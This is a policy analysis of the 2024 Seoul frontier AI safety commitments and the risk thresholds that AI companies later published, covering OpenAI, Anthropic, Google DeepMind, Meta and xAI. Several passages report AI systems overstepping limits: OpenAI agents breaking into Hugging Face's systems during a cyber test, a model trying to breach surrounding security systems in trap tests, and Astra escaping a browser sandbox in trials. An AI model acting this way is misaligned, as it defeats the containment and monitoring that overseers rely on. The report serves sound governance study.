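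*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under such voluntary commitments as "failing". It gives the example of OpenAI, which dissolved its superalignment team, a group that worked on controlling very capable AI, in mid-2024 without triggering any accountability mechanism. Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI itself would judge whether it still gave safety "sufficient resources". The paper describes self-reporting without external verification as the only mechanism, which is a little harsh because some companies let outsiders test their models. But this testing is voluntary, and no institution can compel companies to change, delay or withdraw a model because of the results.

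### Changes from the British guidance of October 2023

In October 2023, the British government published a list of safety practices that contained most of the same ideas, but companies could choose from it or ignore it. The largest change in May 2024 was that sixteen companies made a common set of promises. Some of the wording also became stricter, and some looser.

| Subject | British guidance, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Change |
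|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Stopping | Prepare to pause if the agreed mitigations are missing | Commit not to develop or deploy if mitigations can't keep risk below the threshold | Hardened |
| Publication | Thresholds may be public | Publish a framework by a deadline, explain the thresholds and give examples | Hardened |
| Testability | Several observers with the same information would agree | It should be "possible to assess" a breach | Weakened |
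| Safety margin | Lower buffer thresholds that trigger action | Monitor how close a model is | Weakened |
| Responsibility inside the company | Possible board approval and named individuals | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Weakened |
| Outside verification | Include ways for outsiders to verify | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Dropped as a recommendation |
| Notice to government | When a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment | Share more detailed information "as appropriate" | Dropped as a fixed step |

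Losing the notice to government seems the most serious of these changes. In the invented example, the British guidance would have had the developer contact officials when it found that the unprotected model exceeded the threshold, and again when it estimated the residual risk at 0.01 points. The officials couldn't have blocked the launch, but they could have asked how the developer knew that its safeguards removed 80% of the risk. Under the Seoul text, they might first hear of the problem after the launch.

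Under the British guidance, a company would also describe a model to the authorities before training it and justify, with evidence from smaller models, why the training run did not pose unacceptable risk. The Seoul companies promised no such justification. It would have helped with their promise not to develop dangerous models, which depends on someone assessing the models early enough.

No one has publicly explained these omissions. One possible reason is a lack of suitable authorities to notify, which the UK government had already acknowledged as a possible problem. This was harder to solve in Seoul because the signatories came from six countries. Requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities to their home governments would also have meant asking Zhipu.ai to report them to the Chinese government, which the other governments may not have wanted to encourage.

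The Seoul text is also less detailed than the British guidance on independent testing. The guidance recommended giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safety mitigations, and the ability to fine-tune the model securely. These conditions matter because testers who see only the model with its mitigations can't tell how dangerous a stolen copy would be. Under the Seoul text, companies need only consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, and they don't promise evaluators any particular access.

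The Seoul text is stricter than it looks in how it treats a model's benefits. The British guidance asked companies to consider potential benefits when assessing a model's risks, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 allowed the balance of benefits and risks to influence the response to a warning. Clauses I to IV don't mention benefits. A company can consider them when it chooses its threshold, but clause IV makes no exception for a very useful model that exceeds it. Unlike the policy that ARC Evals proposed in 2023, clause IV also makes no exception for a company facing reckless rivals.

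### How ministers and journalists described the promise

The UK government's press release follows the text of the commitments closely. Its summary repeats "in the extreme", but a later passage uses "in the most extreme circumstances", which favours the narrower reading of the halt clause. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was less careful when he said the commitments "ensure" that the companies will provide transparency and accountability, since nothing in the commitments could ensure either.

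Many journalists made the promise sound stronger than it was. The Associated Press' *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit* reported that companies "will have to hit the kill switch" if they can't mitigate intolerable risks. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, used the same image. A kill switch is a device that shuts down a running system, but the companies promised only to make a decision, using a procedure they would design themselves. However, the Associated Press did call such pledges non-binding, and Sloan pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds.

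If a model breaches the limits, the developer must first try to mitigate the risk, and must halt only if mitigation fails. The invented model is well over its limit without safeguards, but the developer can still release it once safeguards bring the residual risk down to 0.01 points. Some coverage made the subtler mistake of leaving out mitigation. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the companies said they would cease further development if a model breached the limits, and Sloan's summary is similar.

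Each company was due to publish its own risk thresholds by the next summit, in France. As Tech Monitor correctly reported, the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* had a subheading that risk thresholds were "to Be Decided in France", which suggests a joint decision there. The confusion is understandable, since governments at Seoul had separately promised to work on shared thresholds.

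Developers set the threshold and judge the risk, so commercial pressure can influence both before the halt clause applies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also goes further than the wording when it calls the clause a strong pre-commitment which ensures that preventing emergencies "takes precedence over commercial pressures to deploy". The clause would ensure this if someone other than the developer made both decisions.

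### Whether companies should set their own limits

The first reactions were mostly warm, but many appeared in the government's press release, which didn't include opponents. Some endorsements came with conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the governments' international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said it would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledge would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Beth Barnes of METR was excited that many companies had agreed to set "red lines", but she also thought it vital to get international agreement on them, which sixteen separate sets of thresholds would not provide.

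Defenders of the flexible wording could point out that little was known about how to measure these risks. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju was glad that companies could refine their approaches alongside the science. They had a point, because a numerical threshold fixed in May 2024 would have relied on tests that experts expected to replace. The literature on writing safety frameworks was also young. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) surveyed it in February 2025, less than a week before the French summit, and still called the practices "emerging".

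The signatories also differed so much that a single list of required safeguards would have suited some of them badly. Samsung makes phones, while the Technology Innovation Institute said in the press release that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that publishes them can do neither, so it may need to remove a dangerous ability before release.

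Neither argument shows that a company should judge its own model. Uncertain science is a good reason to revise a limit regularly, but an outside body could revise it. Differences between companies matter more for choosing safeguards than for deciding how much harm the public should accept. An attack kills the same number of people whichever company's model helped to plan it. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the same press release, similarly wanted thresholds to be "interoperable" so that they would protect everyone, not only the company that set them.

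Critics focused on this conflict of interest. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide both what is dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits from the perspective of the people affected. ITPro reported that researchers at her institute had called for regulators to have the power to block unsafe models, comparing AI with pharmaceuticals, where the regulator decides whether a product can be sold. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had seen no mention of consequences.

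*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treated governments' interest in setting thresholds as a challenge to industry's self-imposed limits. It called on governments and their AI safety institutes to give developers and evaluators a concrete plan for clear thresholds.

The critics are right that a developer will be tempted to choose a lenient threshold and believe a favourable risk estimate, because it gets the revenue from a launch while other people bear most of the risk. But in May 2024 no regulator was ready to make these decisions instead. The British institute reportedly still lacked the promised early access to models from three of four major developers, and waiting for a capable regulator would have left most companies without thresholds.

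The limits companies set for themselves can also be useful to outsiders if the companies publish them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. If one company accepts an increase of 0.02 points and another accepts 0.1, journalists and legislators can ask the second to justify the difference. A company that promises to stay below 0.02 points and then launches at 0.025 has broken its word in a way that was not possible under the White House pledge.

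This defence depends on thresholds specific enough to show when a company has broken them. The Guardian's reporter doubted that the Seoul agreements had enough detail to show whether someone was even trying to follow them. For the company pledge, most of that detail was supposed to come from the safety frameworks. By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty companies that had promised a framework as having published one.

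## 2024 to 2026: the thresholds companies published

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By March, ten of them had published at least a draft, as had two of the four companies that joined just before the summit. No other signatory had done so by the end of 2025.

### Who published a framework

METR's March 2025 comparison of the frameworks listed Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The first draft of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) has the summit's opening date in its file name, and xAI left the choice of tests and limits to a later version. At most, therefore, companies had published eleven finished frameworks and one draft by the time of the summit.

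The list was the same in December 2025, except that xAI had replaced its draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR gives no reasons for the gaps, and the companies don't seem to have given any publicly.

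Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries had (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories had. In June 2026, the paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight companies in breach of the promise, though it relied on METR's December figures. There is no clear sign that any of the eight has published since. Twelve out of twenty is therefore the best available figure for December 2026, but it may be out of date.

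METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. The exceptions were those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Cohere's framework mostly covers risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, but it is not obvious that a company focused mainly on customer risks has said which severe risks it would find intolerable.

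Companies wrote some of the newer documents as much to comply with legislation as to meet their Seoul commitments. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, published on December 31, 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are both meant to satisfy a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework.

### Help with biological weapons at six companies

Biological weapons are the best case for comparing thresholds, because the large developers have come close to agreeing on one. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, described an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

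The table gives a date for each entry because companies often revise their wording. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI uses the same definition in its governance framework and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Meta and Microsoft entries are from 2025, and both companies have since issued new versions, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). xAI's entry comes from the second draft of its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company has replaced several times, most recently with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

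| Company and date | A model reaches the threshold if it... | Kind | Number | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Capability | None | Not reliably; Anthropic can't yet say in detail which tests will decide |
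| OpenAI, April 2025 | gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Capability | None, apart from the baseline year | Partly; a trial with novices could measure the help, but not whether it is "meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Capability in name, partly risk | None | No; it depends on an estimate of expected harm |
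| Meta, 2025, as quoted by METR | would "uniquely enable" a scenario, such as small groups with little skill reliably carrying out complex laboratory work | Meta calls it a risk threshold, but it rests on capabilities | None | Partly; biologists could test the laboratory work |
| Microsoft, 2025, as quoted by METR | gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with, say, a science education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon | Capability | None | Partly, but the definition has no baseline |
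| xAI, February 2025 draft | scores above a set percentage on a test of practical virology | Capability | 15%, as an example | Yes, with the same test and the same version of the model |

Most of these companies worry about someone with a little scientific training who couldn't make the weapon alone, but they haven't settled how much help is too much. Suppose that in a hypothetical study, novices with a model complete 30% of the steps towards a known pathogen and novices without it complete 20%. Two companies could disagree about whether that difference is meaningful, even if both read their own thresholds correctly.

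The wording on baselines is better than it looks. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make theirs look safer at this stage. Anthropic's definition was once more detailed. The version that METR quoted in March 2025 compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers with money, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise, so outsiders could have designed a trial around it. The current definition contains none of those details.

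At a later step, when Google DeepMind decides whether a model's residual risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a similar one is already available with weak safeguards. This is the second baseline in the first section's invented example, under which the new model passed with no mitigations.

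In 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so its model could arguably have stayed below the threshold if a rival's was equally capable. Meta has since tightened the wording and now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level based on a version of the model without safety mitigations.

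Several companies acknowledge that tests alone can't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached one, but makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some of its tests can show that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is above it. To check OpenAI's decision, outsiders would therefore also need the other evidence, including the results of expert red-teaming and OpenAI's assessment of the quality of its own tests.

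### What the published numbers measure

The 15% limit that xAI's draft gives as an example is a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with text and images about practical laboratory work. xAI puts the average expert virologist's score at 22.1%, so the limit is about two thirds of that. The test measures how well a model answers these questions, which is only indirectly related to the chance of an attack.

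xAI apparently meant the limit to apply to the released model with its safeguards on, since the draft sets it out directly after a list of safeguards. A model that knew every answer but refused to give them would then pass. That is reasonable if the refusals hold, but the score would reveal nothing about what a thief could do with the weights.

Newer models score far above xAI's figure. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 after testing it under its updated framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of that model, gives scores on the same virology test of 51.9 for that version, 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Meta scored the test in the same way, all three scored more than twice as high as the average expert and more than three times xAI's example limit. Meta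 still rated its model "moderate or lower risk" after taking its safeguards into account.

Meta's rating could be right, because troubleshooting questions don't show whether a novice could obtain materials or get through months of laboratory work. But if a company had adopted the 15% limit and tested its models without safeguards, it would have had to act on models like these or explain why the limit was wrong, while a company that uses the word "meaningful" instead doesn't have to do either.

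Other numbers describe how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. xAI's cutoff is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's definition covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-million chance of killing 60 people, though only the first sounds intolerable. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm as well as its severity for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but does not state in its framework what probability it would accept.

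For cyberattacks, some companies put numbers on cost and time. One of Magic's conditions is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta's 2025 framework refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts an average of a month or more to find. These are still capability thresholds, but they give testers something to measure.

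Anthropic's most exact threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. An outsider would struggle to check whether the pace had doubled, because the normal rate is an estimate and much of the evidence is inside the company.

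None of these numbers is a limit on the probability of harm, like the 0.02 percentage points in the invented example.

### Four duties from Seoul

In Seoul the companies promised to identify the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose it, give examples, and take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments as appropriate.

The first duty concerns intolerable risk, but companies have mostly written about risk that is "acceptable". Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached none of its capability levels as acceptable, and a model that has reached one as acceptable once mitigation has brought the risk "to an acceptable level", which is close to circular. METR observed in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what an acceptable level is, and later frameworks haven't supplied one. Google DeepMind also allows itself to accept weaker security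 if the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The Seoul text contains no such exception for a model above a threshold.

The companies describe a procedure for choosing their thresholds. Google DeepMind still uses its 2024 method of working back from severe harms to capabilities. Meta holds workshops with its own and outside experts to identify catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them. These procedures explain why biological weapons are on the list, but not why the limit is where it is or why a slightly less helpful model would be tolerable.

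Google DeepMind explains why it recommends a particular level of security at its biological threshold. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be among the most capable thieves, so it recommends protection against well-resourced criminals and insiders but not the highest level. Readers can dispute that argument, and a similar one for the threshold itself would be useful.

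OpenAI and Anthropic give examples of what would reach their thresholds, while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "reference scenarios" without describing them. At OpenAI's novice threshold, a model gives accurate, detailed information that resembles a conversation with an expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and is good enough for successful troubleshooting. At the next level, the model could carry out the whole process, from design to use, by itself. Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. Its example is a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and an attack at least as bad as COVID-19.

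All the large developers mention outsiders. OpenAI names the most, including the American government, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, whose feedback it uses "where appropriate". Microsoft took advice from internal and external experts on which capabilities to track. Meta accepts that some catastrophic risks can't be assessed properly without government officials' knowledge. Google DeepMind says it "may engage" governments and other outsiders.

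Anthropic wants outside experts to review its risk reports. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review. This is firmer than a promise to consult, but the reviewers judge the company's reasoning after it has set the thresholds. None of the companies identifies outside advice that changed a threshold, so it is hard to know whether the consultation affected the thresholds.

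### Independent gradings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades each company against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields. The benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues. Campos had criticised the first company policies for not setting an acceptable level of risk, and a framework built on capability thresholds is likely to lose marks for the same omission, however good its tests are. That seems fair, since the companies promised at Seoul to decide what risk was intolerable. But the grade measures how closely a document follows practice in older industries, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

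The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists assessed eight companies in six areas: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute also surveyed the companies about outside testing, whistleblowing and how their own staff used models. The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and also had an independent review panel.

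### Thresholds for cyberattacks

The most detailed study of one kind of threshold comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the signatories' published limits on help with cyberattacks. They found that the companies were looking for similar things, such as models that find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) or carry out an attack from start to finish. They also found five weaknesses:

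- The thresholds concentrate on new and spectacular attacks, and may miss AI's gradual effect on common ones.
- They are yes-or-no limits and don't include probabilities.
- They depend on words like "meaningful" and "significant".
- They often lack a clear baseline, or compare a new model with other AI models, so that rising danger can come to seem normal.
- They don't always specify whether the company is assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a particular kind of attacker.

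The third criticism is clearly right, and it applies equally to the biological thresholds. The fourth is less fair to the biological thresholds, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind do name a baseline from before modern AI. Companies can also remove figures from their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

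They propose replacing the yes-or-no limits with estimates from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a probability for every possible state. The links record how one variable affects another, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest. Their worked example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords or installing malware.

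To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, 20% of recipients fall for them, and if it doesn't, 5% do. The expected success rate is 0.6 × 20% plus 0.4 × 5%, or 14%. New tests then raise the 60% to 90%, and the expected rate rises to 18.5%. A company with a limit of 15% would have to act, and anyone could see which evidence had pushed the estimate over the limit.

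Data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues would start with expert estimates, weighting each as if it were a certain number of real observations. Field data would gradually outweigh these estimates. Until then, a company could bring a model back under the limit by adjusting any of dozens of them. A yes-or-no capability threshold is cruder but harder to adjust, which is one reason to keep it as the trigger for action and use the network to decide where to set it. Koessler and colleagues recommended much the same approach.

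The first criticism is now partly out of date. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues said the automated takeover of a fully patched, well-defended network was unlikely and would require several further advances. By September OpenAI had placed a model at its highest level for cyberattacks.

### Claude Opus 4 and the problem of ruling a threshold out

Companies first had to act on these thresholds because they couldn't show that a model was below them. In May 2025, before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. As a precaution, it switched on its ASL-3 protections, which included tighter security for the weights and stronger defences against attempts to get around the model's refusals. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the decision as an example of a framework in use.

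This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, and stricter than the Seoul text, which doesn't say how sure a company must be. OpenAI has done the same, treating models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. Anthropic has kept the protections through later rewrites of its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

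A company can more easily treat a model as over a threshold, as a precaution, when it already has the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of treating the model as over the threshold. Outsiders could examine the report's argument, but they had no agreed test for overruling it.

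### OpenAI's Astra reaches the "critical" level

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a company declaring a threshold reached. OpenAI classes a model as critical for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

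On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. The company had come to that conclusion the night before. It tightened controls on Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

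By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August.
- During that second test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.
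- In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

This is much better evidence than is usually available for judging a phrase like "meaningful assistance". An outside expert with access to the model could repeat the trial and see whether the attack works. OpenAI still had to judge whether a browser and an operating system counted as "many" systems, but few people would disagree with its decision.

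The threshold's effect on OpenAI's pace is harder to judge. The company reports delaying parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident that did not involve Astra. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

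OpenAI then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other defences, including automated filters and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, to catch the rest.

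OpenAI also set traps for the models, using the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

All of this fits the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI published far more about its reasons than the commitments required. But OpenAI did not state how much residual risk would have been too much, so outsiders can check that Astra reached the critical level but not whether it was safe enough to release.

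## 2025 to 2026: how companies revised the promise to halt

In Seoul, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their rules depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its rules for cases where a rival is careless. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, arguing that the world could be less safe if it alone stopped. Both companies still held back models or training later that year.

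### OpenAI's limits and its exception for rivals

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with "high" capability. A model with "critical" capability needs safeguards during development too. The framework also calls for a halt to further development, but only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards a critical model requires.

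Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier refusal to release anything above "medium". The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score with its safeguards on, while "high" now describes what the model can do without them. Under either version, OpenAI could release a dangerous model with good enough safeguards. However, the new standard, that risk be "sufficiently minimized", lacks the kind of published definition that "medium" had. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred the new structure but complained that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

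The exception for rivals applies if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, on four conditions that it summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

- It has rigorously confirmed that the danger has changed.
- It judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
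- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions for doing so make this less alarming, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. One condition is that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, which is easy if the rival has almost none.

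Google DeepMind can take other public models into account when it judges residual risk. It also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Microsoft made a firmer commitment in its 2025 framework, promising to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model at its "critical" level and not to release one at its "high" level until mitigation had lowered the risk. Microsoft and Meta have since replaced those frameworks.

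### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company broadened this exception in October 2024. The revised policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

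That exception was in a footnote, and the main text was much more emphatic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety measures keep the risks below acceptable levels. Readers could easily read this as an unconditional promise, and GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't correct them.

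Anthropic had also been loosening details. In October 2024, it dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety margin in its tests. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's refusals than from one employee stealing the weights. That is plausible, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard that same month.

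### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will work towards the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. This would probably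 require Level 4 security on the research organisation RAND's scale, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish its findings. It expects to lead the industry but won't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

GovAI points out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it broke even its unconditional promise of ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons.

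Three new procedures take over part of the old promise's job.

Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. Some goals are specific enough to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could get past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company reported success in October, after comparing an automated system with those outsiders' results on its biological filters. Another goal, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is a policy proposal on how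 fast AI development should proceed.

Every three to six months, Anthropic writes a risk report on its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It has to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether that case is good enough. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

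Outside experts must review one of Anthropic's reports if it both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and has had so much removed from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree publicly but can't stop a release.

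In the invented example from the first section, rivals' models have already raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.10% to 0.14%, and Anthropic's new model would raise it to 0.15%. Anthropic's 2023 policy ignored rivals' models when measuring risk, so the new model would have counted as adding 0.05 percentage points. With a limit of 0.02 points, the company would have had to wait for better safeguards unless it used an exception. Under version 3.0, it would have to acknowledge the 0.05-point increase if it considered the risk significant. It could then argue that its model added only 0.01 points, compare its safeguards with its rivals', describe its efforts to get regulation, and go ahead if the board and the trust agreed.

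### The remaining promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
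| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay development and deployment until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic still promises to delay both development and deployment in two situations, so PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* slightly overstates the change in reporting that Anthropic replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language.

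But neither promise to delay applies if several companies are close to building highly capable models and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful. That looks like the most likely situation, and it is the one Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

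### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

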